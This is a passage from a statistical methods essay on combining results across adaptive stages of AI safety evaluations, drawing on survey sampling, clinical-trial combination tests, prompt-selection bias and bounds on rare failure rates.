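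All three unbiased ways of combining the stages are less accurate than the biased pooled mean. The pooled mean is barely more accurate than the estimate from a fixed run of the same average size, so the evaluator gains almost no accuracy by adapting.

This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. The sequential Cramér–Rao bound implies that no unbiased estimate of a pass/fail rate p can have a variance below p × (1 − p) divided by the average number of tests, however the evaluator decides when to continue. Here the limit is 475 / 25 = 19, which the fixed run reaches. Tests of a single category at the same price are equally informative on average, so moving them from one run to another doesn't add information. Adaptation can help when the evaluator can move effort from a stratum where results vary little to one where they vary a lot, or from expensive tests to cheap ones.

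### Why precision weights fail for pass/fail data

The precision-weighted rule's estimate averages 2.2%, less than half the true rate. The estimated variance of a stage with observed failure rate y and n tests is y × (1 − y) / n. If a stage has no failures, the estimated variance is zero, so its precision is infinite and it gets all the weight.

Suppose the first ten prompts produce two failures and the next 30 produce none. The pooled mean is 2 / 40 = 5%, but the precision-weighted rate is 0%, which ignores the two failures. In the running example, precision weighting gives 0% unless both stages contain a failure, and both do in only 32% of runs.

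The problem is milder but remains when both stages have failures. A stage with one failure in 30 has an estimated variance about a third as large as a stage with three in 30, so the rule gives more weight to the stage that happened to look safer. If the failure rate is above 50%, the rule favours the stage that looked less safe. Adding a small constant to each count before computing the variance stops one stage from taking all the weight, but the weights still depend on the results. An evaluator who wants precision weights can use variances from an earlier model, or use planned sample sizes instead, since both are fixed before scoring.

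### Why an underestimate can matter more

The last row of the table shows that when failures are rare, an uninformative estimate can have a small mean squared error. An evaluator who reports 0% without running any tests has a typical error of 5.0 points, which is smaller than the error with equal stage weights. When the true rate is 5%, a report can be at most 5 points too low but much more than 5 points too high, so low reports have small squared errors.

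Leaving out needed safeguards and adding unneeded ones don't usually harm a developer equally. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any category with a reported failure rate above 3%. A category that fails 5% of the time would go without them in 53% of runs with the pooled mean, 46% with equal stage weights and 28% with a fixed run of 25 prompts. But a category that fails only 1% of the time would get safeguards in 22% of fixed runs, compared with 7% under the adaptive rule with the pooled mean. The adaptive rule uses about 17 prompts on average for such a category.

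If unnecessary safeguards do little harm and a missed fault does a lot, the fixed run is clearly better here, although the typical errors of 4.3 and 4.4 points are too close to show it. Evaluators who plan to act on a threshold should compare combination rules by how often each leads to the wrong action.

Underestimates also tend to occur together. Nie and colleagues simulated four common bandit rules with five options each, and found that a run was much more likely to underestimate many of the five means than only a few. Summing estimates across hazard categories therefore won't cancel these errors.

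### When effort moves between strata

Suppose two hazard categories have equal weight and both fail 5% of the time. The evaluator runs 20 tests in each, then 50 more in the category with more failures and 10 more in the other. Pooling the stages within each category and averaging the two rates gives an estimate of 4.5% on average, with a typical error of 2.2 points. Weighting the two stages equally within each category removes the bias but raises the typical error to 2.6 points. Running 50 tests in each category would also have given an unbiased estimate, with a typical error of 2.2 points. Equal stage weighting requires the 10 additional tests in the category with fewer failures, because that category would otherwise have no second-stage rate.

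In the example of office and security requests, the strata differ, so adaptation could help. But allocating tests by where failures appear puts too many on security requests. With 700 security tests and 300 office tests, weighting the strata properly gives a nearly unbiased total with a standard error of 0.54 percentage points. The standard error would have been 0.50 points with tests allocated in proportion to traffic, and 0.41 with Neyman allocation, which uses about 690 office tests and 310 security tests. Office requests need most of the tests because they make up 90% of traffic, even though they rarely fail. Correct weights can remove the bias from a bad allocation but can't recover the lost precision.

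An evaluator who draws each test's stratum at random can either apply probability weights or compute each stratum's mean from the number of tests actually run in it. The second method is usually slightly more precise. As Hait explains, choosing strata at random adds variance that depends on how much the strata's averages differ. With 1,000 tests drawn at random in proportion to traffic, the standard error is 0.53 points, compared with 0.50 for exactly 900 office and 100 security tests.

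### Sending the unclear cases to experts

Evaluations often start with low-effort grading and use a more laborious method only for the difficult cases. Survey statisticians solved the same problem in the 1940s. *Sample Designs and Estimators for Multimode Surveys With Face-to-Face Data Collection* (Brick and DeMatteis, 2023) describes how Hansen and Hurwitz (1946) surveyed shops by post, then sent interviewers to a random sample of those that didn't reply. This design is called *double sampling* or two-phase sampling. The interviewers got answers from virtually all the shops they visited, so the weighted estimates were unbiased. The American Community Survey uses a similar design for households that don't respond online or by post.

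An evaluator can do the same with transcripts. Suppose an automatic grader settles 900 of 1,000 transcripts, finds 18 violations among them, and leaves the other 100 unresolved. The evaluator picks 25 of the unresolved transcripts at random and sends them to experts, who find 8 violations.

Each transcript the experts read stands for four unresolved ones, so their 8 violations represent 32. Together with the 18 from the automatic grader, that makes an estimated 50 violations in 1,000 transcripts, or 5.0%. As a formula, this is

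0.9 × 18/900 + 0.1 × 8/25 = 5.0%

Plain pooling gives 26 / 925 = 2.8% because it leaves out the 75 unread transcripts, which are mostly like the ones with a 32% violation rate. Ignoring all the unresolved cases gives 2.0%.

The estimate is unbiased even though the first phase decides which transcripts go to experts. The experts' rate is weighted by the unresolved share, 100 / 1,000, whether they read 25 transcripts or 50. The evaluator could therefore choose between 25 and 50 after seeing the automatic results. But the evaluator couldn't wait for the experts' verdicts on the first 25 before deciding whether to continue, because that would bias the experts' rate in the same way as the pooled mean in the ten-prompt example.

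Sampling the difficult cases reduces precision. If experts read all 100, the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points. With 50 it is about 0.8, and with 25 it is about 1.1. The most efficient share to send is

√( (c₁/c₂) × S₂² / (S² − W₂ × S₂²) )

where c₁ is the cost of producing and automatically grading a transcript, c₂ the cost of an expert review, S² the variance of the scores over all transcripts, S₂² the variance among the unresolved ones, and W₂ the unresolved share. With the figures above, sending a quarter is right if an expert review costs about 135 times as much as an automatically graded transcript. If it costs only 20 times as much, experts should read about 65%.

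Sometimes experts can't decide either. Suppose they settle only 20 of their 25 transcripts and find 8 violations. Brick and DeMatteis compare two ways to fill such gaps, and both can be applied to transcripts. The first assumes that the undecided transcripts resemble the other difficult ones, which gives 0.018 + 0.1 × 8/20 = 5.8%. The second scales up all the graded results equally, including the easy ones, and gives 5.1%. It is unbiased only if undecided, other difficult and easy transcripts all have the same violation rate, which is implausible when the observed rates are 40% for difficult transcripts and 2% for easy ones. It is safest to report the limits as well, which are 5.0% if none of the five undecided transcripts is a violation and 7.0% if all five are.

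Brick and DeMatteis also propose a hybrid design that combines two independent samples, one using only the cheap method and the other using both. In their illustration, 10,000 interviews from the hybrid are worth about 8,770 independent ones, compared with about 3,500 for ordinary double sampling. Much of the gain comes from spreading interviews over more places, which has no direct counterpart in grading transcripts. The sample that uses only the cheap method is unbiased only if the cases it leaves out resemble the ones it covers. With their weights of 70% and 30%, the transcript example would average 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.9%, so this design is unsuitable for difficult transcripts.

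Double sampling assumes that the automatic grader is right about the 900 transcripts it settles. If the grader may be wrong about some of them, experts need to check a random sample of the 900 as well. The experts must also use the same definition of a violation as the grader, or the two phases will measure different things.

### Adaptively weighted estimates

Probability weights remove the bias of an adaptive run but can make the estimate vary widely. Hadad and colleagues look for intermediate weights that accept a little bias in exchange for a more reliable confidence interval.

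Their example has two options whose scores follow the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In an AI evaluation, these could be two attack methods that work equally well. The evaluator draws each option half the time during the first half of the run, then draws the option with the higher average 90% of the time.

An option that falls behind by chance gets only 10% of the later draws, so each of those results is weighted by ten. In such runs, the variance of the probability-weighted estimate is nearly four times as large as in runs where the option leads. Over many runs, the estimates are therefore a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one. They are correct on average, but even with more draws they don't follow the normal distribution that standard confidence intervals assume.

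Hadad and colleagues begin with a score for every draw t, including draws that went to the other option:

Γ_t = m_t + (D_t / e_t) × (Y_t − m_t)

Here D_t is 1 if the evaluator drew this option and 0 otherwise, e_t is the probability of drawing it, Y_t is the observed result, and m_t is a running guess at the option's average based on earlier draws. The guess works as a control variate, so it can be wrong without causing bias. The estimate is then

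Σ h_t × Γ_t / Σ h_t

where the evaluation weight h_t depends only on what the evaluator knew before draw t. If every h_t equals 1, this is an unbiased probability-weighted estimate. If h_t equals e_t and the guess is always zero, the probabilities cancel and the result is very nearly the pooled mean. Other choices lie between them.

The main condition for a valid interval is that the sum of h_t² / e_t, which tracks the estimate's variance, is nearly the same in every long run. Setting h_t = √e_t meets this condition exactly, because every term is then 1. A rarely drawn option still has a wide interval, but the error divided by its estimated standard error follows the normal curve, so the usual calculation works.

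For 10,000 draws in this example, the large-sample formulas give the following figures for one option:

| Estimate | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean | −0.0027 | 0.0154 |
| Probability weights (h = 1) | 0 | 0.0194 |
| Adaptive weights (h = √e) | −0.0015 | 0.0162 |
| Equal draws throughout, plain average | 0 | 0.0141 |

The adaptive weights remove almost half of the pooled mean's bias and most of the extra scatter of the probability weights. The remaining bias arises because the sum of the weights in the denominator is random. This bias shrinks as the run gets longer, and the interval accounts for it. Drawing equally from both options would still have measured either one more accurately. But an evaluator who wanted the extra draws on the apparent leader for another reason, such as finding more failures, can get a valid estimate afterwards with this method.

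The method needs large samples and known probabilities, so it doesn't suit a category with 15 prompts or a red team that decides by instinct when to move on. It also doesn't work for an option that the evaluator abandoned after a few draws, because the number of results must keep growing. Hadad and colleagues warn that equal evaluation weights can fail when several options tie for best, even if each keeps a minimum chance of selection. The draws may concentrate on one of them by chance, so no single run resembles the average run.

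### What clinical trials do

Drug trials face these problems with much more at stake in each result, and their statisticians separate the decision from the estimate. For the decision, they often use a *combination test*, in which they compute a separate p-value for each stage and combine the p-values by a rule fixed in advance. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true.

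Suppose an evaluator wants to rule out a failure rate of 10% or more. The first 40 tests produce one failure, which has a p-value of 0.080. The evaluator then decides to run 80 more tests, which produce four failures, with a p-value of 0.088. Neither result is significant at the 5% level on its own. Fisher's rule multiplies the two p-values and rejects the hypothesis that the failure rate is 10% or more, at the 5% level, if the product is below 0.0087. Here the product is 0.0071, so the evaluator can conclude that the failure rate is below 10%.

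Combining the two stages' p-values works for any second-stage size, chosen for any reason, as long as the evaluator settles the size before the second stage begins. If the true rate is 10% or more, the probability that the second p-value falls below any given level is at most that level, whatever the first stage's results. The evaluator needs to fix the rule for combining the stages in advance, but doesn't need a written rule for choosing the size.

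A common alternative converts each p-value into a standard normal score Z and adds the scores with fixed weights:

Z = √w × Z₁ + √(1 − w) × Z₂

With equal weights, the same data give a combined p-value of 0.026, compared with 0.042 for Fisher's rule. An ordinary test of 5 failures in 120 would give 0.016, but that p-value isn't guaranteed to be valid here because the test doesn't account for how the evaluator chose the 80 tests. Fixed weights still have the drawback that each second-stage test counts for less than each first-stage test, because the 80 tests in the second stage together get the same weight as the 40 in the first.

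Statisticians can calculate the bias of the adaptive rule and correct the estimate for it. In the ten-prompt example, the pooled mean averages p − 0.417 × p × (1 − p)¹⁰ when the true rate is p. The corrected rate is the value of p at which this average equals the observed rate. Three failures in 40 prompts, an observed rate of 7.5%, give a corrected rate of about 9.0%. When the true rate is 5%, the corrected rate averages 4.5%, compared with 3.75% for the pooled mean, and has a typical error of 4.8 points. Its bias and typical error both lie between those of the pooled mean and equal stage weights. The corrected rate is still 0% after 15 prompts with no failures. Nie and colleagues propose another correction, which chooses the rate that best explains the results given the selection decisions they led to, and report that it reduced both bias and estimation error in their experiments.

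Both corrections require the evaluator to know what they would have done after every possible first-stage result. A combination test doesn't require this, so it is more suitable when people choose the next step by judgment, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does.

Current regulatory guidance supports this division of labour without prescribing methods. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. It covers only adaptations planned before the trial, and calls for the plan to include the rules for combining evidence across stages. It warns that changing a trial's sample size in response to the estimated effect can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysis ignores the change. The draft says sponsors should evaluate mean squared error,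 but that the main estimate should have "limited to no bias". It also says they should check whether the stages disagree unexpectedly before interpreting the combined result.

The draft generally recommends methods that stay valid if the trial departs from its planned adaptation rule. Its example is a trial that plans to pick the more effective of two doses but finds an unexpected safety problem with the higher one. If a method is valid only when the trial follows the rule exactly, the trial's designers have to state this in the protocol. An evaluator may similarly need to abandon a planned allocation when an early test reveals a dangerous fault, so they should choose an analysis that would still be valid after the change.

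E20's legal status is still weak. The ICH endorsed the draft for consultation in June 2025, and FDA published it that September, marked "Not for implementation". The final guideline the ICH Assembly adopted in June 2026 was an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. The Assembly scheduled another meeting for November 17 and 18. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports that the ICH then announced it had adopted a guideline on how long drugs remain stable. A final version of E20 may since have replaced the draft, so it is worth checking before citing it.

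*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies praised the guideline overall but told the European Medicines Agency that sponsors would need more effort to justify an adaptive trial than a conventional one. The complaint is reasonable where an adaptive design clearly needs fewer patients or less money. But in the ten-prompt example, adapting made the estimate no more accurate and hid failures more often, and a short comparison with a fixed run was enough to show this. Asking evaluators for that comparison would add very little work.

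### Matching the estimate to the adaptation

| What the evaluator changed | Suitable estimate | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in response to scores | Stratum means weighted to the target mix | An allocation fixed before scoring |
| The size of the next stage in one category | Fixed stage weights if bias matters most, or a bias-corrected pooled mean if the rule is known | A second stage in every case for fixed weights, or a complete written rule for the correction |
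| The split between strata | Fixed stage weights within each stratum, then target weights | Some tests in every stratum at every stage |
| The chance of drawing each item | Probability weights, such as LURE | Recorded chances above zero and a fixed number of draws |
| The chance of drawing each option, with very uneven results | Adaptive weights, as Hadad and colleagues propose | Large samples and recorded chances |
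| Who grades the unclear cases | Double sampling | A random sample of unclear cases that experts can nearly always settle |
| The next stage's size, by judgment, before a yes-or-no decision | A combination test for the decision, with each stage's rate reported beside it | A combination rule fixed in advance and new tests in each stage |

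## What a combined result means when the test changes between stages

All these ways of combining stages assume that every stage measures the same rate. Weights can correct for testing one category too often, but not for a change in the test itself.

The UK AI Security Institute reportedly ran attack simulations on two checkpoints (versions saved at different times) of Claude Mythos Preview. The checkpoint in its April 2026 results completed 3 of 10 simulations, and a later one, reported in May, completed 6 of 10. Pooling the results gives 9 of 20, or 45%, which is neither checkpoint's rate. Changing the weights doesn't fix this, because any weighted average that includes both results falls between 30% and 60%. To get the later checkpoint's rate, an evaluator has to use only the later results.

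The difference between the two results may be due to chance. If the checkpoints were equally capable and 9 of the 20 runs succeeded, their success counts would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. But with only ten runs per checkpoint, the true difference could also be large. The exact 95% confidence interval for the later checkpoint's success rate alone runs from 26% to 88%.

Pooling might give a more accurate figure for the later checkpoint. With success rates near 50%, the pooled rate has a smaller typical error than the later ten runs alone if the two checkpoints' true rates differ by less than about 22 percentage points. The evaluator can't tell from 20 runs whether the difference is that small. If newer checkpoints tend to be more capable, pooling makes the later one look weaker than it is, which is the more dangerous error in a test of attack skills.

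Weighting works when the estimand includes both versions. If 70% of customers use the older checkpoint and 30% use the newer one, the two versions are strata, and the success rate across all customers is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 60% = 39%. Most changes made during an evaluation have no such shares to use as weights. The table shows what happens when an evaluator makes a change halfway through and averages two stages of equal size. The first row uses *AutoformBench*'s results for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the others are invented.

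| Change | Rate before | Rate after | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a tool that compiles a full project | 33% | 51% | 42% |
| Allowing five attempts instead of one, each with a 10% chance of success | 10% | 41% | 25% |
| Replacing a grader that flags some harmless answers with one that misses some violations | 6.7% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Removing a filter that blocks 90% of harmful answers | 2% | 20% | 11% |

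Some of these changes are easy to correct for. The evaluator can run the new grader on stored transcripts from the first stage. If the logs record every attempt separately, the evaluator can also compute a one-attempt score from the second stage. A new tool or checkpoint requires new runs.

### Surveys that change their methods on purpose

Household surveys often change their methods partway through and still publish a single figure. Groves and Heeringa (2006), in *Responsive design for household surveys*, gave this practice its name and a general form. People had become less willing to answer surveys, so researchers could no longer predict what a good response rate would cost. A *responsive design* has four steps:

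1. Before the survey, the researchers list the features that may affect its cost and errors, such as the payment offered to respondents.
2. They choose indicators of cost and error and monitor them during the first phases.
3. They change the features in later phases, following rules that trade cost against error.
4. They combine the data from all phases into one estimate.

The fourth step makes sense because a survey's estimand usually doesn't depend on how the interviewer persuaded people to respond. The share of women who have children is the same whether the survey pays $40 or $80. A higher payment mainly changes who answers. In an AI evaluation, the tools and the number of attempts are often part of what the score means, so evaluators can't use this step without checking what they changed between stages.

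Surveys can have the same problem if a new procedure changes the answers. Researchers on the National Comorbidity Survey Replication, a US survey of mental health, tried interviewing two adults instead of one in a random quarter of the households with at least two eligible adults. A second interview took 4.7 calls on average, compared with 7.2 for a single respondent. But 16.1% of the second respondents reported having had major depression at some point, compared with 13.4% of the first. This was the only significant difference among many comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Members of a household also tend to resemble each other, which raised the variance of the estimated rates of illness by 10–15% in these households. The researchers decided not to expand the practice.

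### What to monitor and when to switch

People who don't respond bias a survey only if their answers would have differed. Groves and Heeringa use a formula for this bias:

bias = Cov(y, p) / average of p

where y is a person's answer and p is their probability of responding. Suppose half of the population responds 80% of the time and would say yes 30% of the time, while the other half responds 40% of the time and would say yes 50% of the time. The true share of yes answers is 40%, but the respondents' average is 36.7%. The covariance is −0.02 and the average response probability is 0.6, which gives the same bias of −3.3 percentage points.

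An *error-sensitive indicator* is a figure that this bias should affect more than any other. When the bias comes from people interviewers can't reach, one candidate is the share of households with a single employed person and either a locked entrance or an answering machine. In a series of telephone surveys, this share was 2.2% after one call to each household, 3.12% after ten and 3.15% after fifteen. The surveys' main estimates all depended less on the number of calls. Once this indicator stops changing, more calls will probably change the other estimates little.

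Under one set of procedures, an estimate approaches a stable value called the *phase capacity*. Once a phase reaches it, continuing in the same way costs money and changes almost nothing. The researchers should then switch to *complementary features*, which make up for the weaknesses of the earlier ones. For example, a telephone call may reach someone whose building has a locked entrance, and a larger payment may persuade someone with no interest in the topic.

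A health survey in Chicago switched in this way after about 2,000 interviews. The researchers raised the payment from $60 to $100 and followed up only half of the people interviewers considered unlikely to take part. Interviewers' time per completed interview fell from 19.2 to 15.4 hours, even though the remaining people should have been harder to recruit.

### The National Survey of Family Growth

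Groves and Heeringa's main example is the 2002–2003 round of the National Survey of Family Growth, a US survey of people aged 15 to 44. That round had three phases, lasting 9, 37 and 6 weeks.

The first phase covered a quarter of the main sampling areas and had no limit on the number of calls. Staff plotted each key estimate against the number of calls needed to get the interviews. After 10 to 14 calls, nearly all the estimates were stable enough that further calls wouldn't have changed the conclusions. The researchers therefore set a limit of 10 to 14 calls for the later phases, which saved an estimated 800 to 1,000 hours of interviewers' time.

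By the end of the second phase, the response rate was about 64%. Teenagers had responded more often than older people, probably because $40 meant more to them. The last phase was a form of double sampling. The researchers chose a sample of the areas where people had not yet responded and sent their most productive interviewers there. They paid adults the $40 in advance and promised another $40 for a completed interview.

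About 40% of these people responded, which raised the overall weighted rate to between 78% and 79% (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.784). The gap in response rates between teenagers and the oldest group fell from 6 to 3 percentage points. The new respondents also reported more sexual experience than earlier ones, as expected from an older group. The estimates looked stable after 14 calls because the first procedure had reached its limit, but a different procedure brought in people with different answers.

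The last phase reduced precision because some areas had up to four times the selection probability of others. In simulations run before the selection, the resulting weights raised the variance by about 20%, which is equivalent to losing one interview in six. Groves and Heeringa accepted this to save money on travel, which took up about 38% of interviewers' working day.

They also admit that they can't fully calculate the uncertainty of the final estimates. The usual formulas treat the first phase's findings as fixed. If the survey were repeated, the first phase might lead them to choose a limit of 8 calls or a different payment, and the final estimate would vary for that reason too. One remedy is to divide the sample at random into several parts and run each part through all the phases separately, so that the spread of their results includes the effect of different decisions. This is expensive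 in a household survey, but an evaluator can do much the same in simulation with little compute.

### How much responsive designs gain

Later evidence is less encouraging than these examples. In 2017, Tourangeau and three colleagues described such designs as an attempt "to do more with less" while surveys were becoming harder to run. His later review, *Science and survey management*, finds that the designs produced modest improvements in how well samples represent the population, or modest savings, and that some backfired.

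In 16 experiments on a later round of the National Survey of Family Growth, researchers asked interviewers to prioritize certain households. Those households received significantly more calls in only seven of them, and response rates rose significantly in only two. In another study, interviewers earned double for interviews with people who were unlikely to respond. The response rate rose by about one percentage point, but the estimated bias also rose.

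Stopping the calls earlier often worked better. In a simulation based on a Swedish survey, the estimated bias was lowest after 5 to 10 calls and then grew. Ending the calls to each group once half its members had responded would have produced the most balanced sample, with over a third fewer calls.

Tourangeau also questions the last phase of the family growth survey. That phase favoured areas where people seemed likely to respond, which could bring in more people like those who had already answered. An evaluator who moves effort to tasks where the current method works well could make the same mistake.

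### When a score stops rising

Phase capacity also applies to elicitation. If a score stops rising when the evaluator adds attempts or tokens, the procedure has reached its limit, but the model might still score higher under a different procedure. In *AutoformBench*, more than half of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes came after it had filled its first context window, so a procedure that stopped there would have missed them.

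*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements at several levels of effort. The study searched for better prompts for eleven open-weight models using two automatic methods: random search and DSPy, a program that optimizes prompts. The table shows the scores of one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each score after a search is close to the average over the prompts the search kept.

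| Tokens spent on the search | DSPy | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| None (default prompt) | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| 500,000 | 33.9% | 21.3% |
| 1.5 million | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| 3 million | 34.2% | 31.3% |
| 6.5 million | 34.3% | 31.9% |

Both methods level off, but at different scores. Random search levels off at about 32%, which can't be the model's limit because its default prompt already scored slightly higher. An evaluator who had seen only random search might still mistake that score for the limit. The default scores differ between the two columns, so the gap between DSPy and random search isn't an exact comparison of the methods.

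An estimate can also plateau for a while and then start moving again, as Groves and Heeringa warn. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model Yi-1.5 scored 16.2% on mathematics after a random search with 1.5 million tokens, 16.4% with 3 million, and 18.7% with 6.5 million. Part of the last increase may be luck in which prompts the search found, but stopping at 3 million tokens would have missed it.

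Noise can make a rising score look flat. With 200 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. If every doubling of the token budget adds 2 points, an evaluator comparing neighbouring budgets could easily miss the gain, although five doublings would add 10 points. Groves and Heeringa suggest continuing with very large effort on at least part of the sample. An evaluator could do this on a random subset of tasks, and also watch the tasks that extra effort seems most likely to help, such as long ones that the model almost finishes. If the score stays flat on both, a new tool or a different prompt is a better use of the budget than more tokens.

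### Choosing the best setup on the same data

Evaluators often try several prompts or agent setups early in a run and continue with the one that scores highest. Its early score is too high on average, because lucky results made it more likely to be chosen.

Suppose three setups all have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on a separate set of 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of the three scores is on average 0.85 standard errors above the true rate, or 54.2%. If the evaluator then runs the highest-scoring setup on 200 new tasks and pools all 300 results, the pooled success rate averages 51.4%.

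Using only the 200 new tasks removes the bias but leaves less data. With three setups, the typical error is 3.5 points, compared with 3.0 for the pooled result, so pooling is slightly more accurate. With 20 setups, the winner's first score averages 59.3% and pooling has a typical error of 4.0 points, so using only the new tasks both avoids the bias and gives a smaller typical error.

Zhang and colleagues measured this inflation in simulations where they knew the true scores. Every prompt was equally good, and they scored all of them on the same 500 items. The best score was too high by an average of 1.5 points with 3 prompts and 4.0 points with 50. In a similar simulation with 50 prompts, an ordinary 95% interval around the best score contained the true value only 49.3% of the time.

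Unequal effort can also determine which system looks better. When one of two equally good systems was tested with 50 prompts and the other with 3, the one with 50 had the higher best score 94% of the time.

Their remedy is called SIREN, short for "selection-aware inference for repeated-split evaluation":

1. A search on one set of items produces a shortlist of prompts, which then stays fixed.
2. The evaluator takes a separate pool of items and splits it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
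3. The scores on the first half determine a weight for each prompt. If prompt k scores s_k, its weight is proportional to exp(s_k / τ), where a smaller τ puts more weight on the best prompts.
4. The evaluator computes the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the held-out half.
5. They repeat this with several random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

SIREN's confidence interval accounts for each item's effect on both the choice of weights and the final score. The weights change smoothly with the scores because abrupt choices make the interval unreliable when two prompts are nearly tied. In that situation, picking a single winner in each split reduced the coverage of a 95% interval to 89.8%. The guarantee applies only to the fixed shortlist and doesn't cover how the result would vary if the search ran again.

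Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions, with eleven models, two search methods and four search budgets, which makes 176 combinations. They compared it with three simpler ways to report a score. The table shows the average error of each in percentage points. A positive number means the reported score was too high.

| Questions and search method | Best score on the same data | Best on one half, scored on the other | Same, averaged over ten splits | SIREN |
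|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |
| All, each method against its own target | +0.22 | −0.66 | −0.44 | −0.05 |

SIREN looks far better in the first four rows, which measure every method against SIREN's own target. The experiments set τ to 1, which makes the weights almost equal. For example, two prompts that score 40% and 30% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The target is therefore close to the average score of the shortlisted prompts, while a developer would normally deploy the best one. Most of the 3.06 points in the top row could come from this difference.

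The last row compares each method with the expected score of the rule it uses. The best score on the same data is then only 0.22 points too high. SIREN's average error is closer to zero, but its errors are typically about the same size, at 0.24 points. Both methods were right in 165 of 176 cases about whether the search had improved on the default prompt.

The 0.22 probably understates the inflation, because this comparison treats the observed scores as true scores, so a prompt that was lucky across the full pool of items counts as good. The simulations avoid this problem, but they assume that all prompts are equally good, which makes lucky winners more likely. An evaluator who wants the score of one chosen prompt would do best to run it on items that weren't used to choose it.

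### Keeping stages comparable

New items solve the selection problem, but they don't show how much a change of procedure affected the score. For that, the evaluator needs an *overlap sample*, a random set of items run under both the old and the new procedure.

Suppose the evaluator adds a tool and runs 100 tasks with and without it. The model solves 15 tasks only with the tool and 5 only without it, so the tool adds 10 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

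√( (0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²) / 100 ) = 4.4 points

If each procedure were run on a different set of 100 tasks, with success rates of 50% and 60%, the standard error of the difference would be 7.0 points. Separate samples would need about 260 tasks each to be as precise as the overlap sample, because running both procedures on the same tasks removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others.

The evaluator must choose at random which tasks to rerun with the new tool. If the evaluator reruns only the failed tasks, a model that succeeds half the time on each task will pass about half of them on the second try, even if the tool does nothing.

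Evaluators can also use the overlap to convert old results. If 400 tasks gave a success rate of 50% without the tool, and rerunning a random 100 of them with it shows a gain of 10 points, the estimate with the tool is 60%. Its standard error is 4.5 points, only slightly below the 4.9 points from the 100 new runs alone. The old results are more useful when the change has little effect. If only 4 of the 100 tasks had changed from failure to success, converting the old results would have reduced the standard error from about 5 points to 3.

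If several things change at once, a single overlap sample shows only their combined effect. An evaluator who adds a tool and doubles the token limit would need to try each change separately on a random group of tasks to learn which one mattered. Comparing two checkpoints also requires keeping the older one available.

When no overlap is possible, evaluators should report each stage separately, with its checkpoint, tools, limits, grader and safeguards. For the two Mythos checkpoints, they would report 3 successes in 10 runs, with an interval from 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10, with an interval from 26% to 88%. The earlier successes still show that an attack was possible, which may be enough for a decision about security. A decision about the later checkpoint's success rate should use only that checkpoint's runs. If ten are too few, the evaluator should do more runs of that checkpoint, because adding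 the earlier results would narrow the interval without making it more trustworthy.

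## Failures too rare for the first stage to show

Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate near 50% precisely, but they usually include both successes and failures. When failures are rare, a first stage usually shows none, so the evaluator has almost no information for deciding how to divide the remaining effort.

### What a clean pilot can rule out

If a model fails on 0.5% of the prompts in a hazard category, the chance that it passes all 20 prompts in a pilot is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. The observed failure rate and variance are then both zero, so a rule that allocates tests by variance gives the category no further tests. The true standard deviation is √(0.005 × 0.995), or about 0.07. If the only other category has the same weight and a 20% failure rate, the first category should get 15% of the tests.

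The other 10% of pilots overestimate the failure rate. One failure in 20 gives an estimated rate of 5%, ten times the true rate, and an estimated spread three times too large. No pilot of this size can produce an estimate near 0.5%.

The error is worse in a category with a large weight. In the example of office and security requests, Neyman allocation gives about 690 of 1,000 tests to office requests, which fail 1% of the time. A pilot of 20 office requests would show no failures in 82% of runs. If the evaluator then ran all the remaining tests on security requests, the weighted estimate would be about 2.0% instead of 2.9%.

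A test run with no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an evaluator can rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. The table applies this bound to a service that handles a million such requests a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
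|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The tests must be a random sample of the requests in question. The evaluator may check the results after every test, because this is the betting game in which the gambler stakes everything each time. But they can't restart the count after a failure.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) warns that behaviour developers never saw in testing is likely to become prominent in deployment. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a volume of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times a day. Ruling out that failure rate by plain testing would cost $3 million at a dollar per test.

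Asking each question only once also hides rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9%.

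An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could account for part of the increase. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never failed.

### Keeping a quiet category in the test

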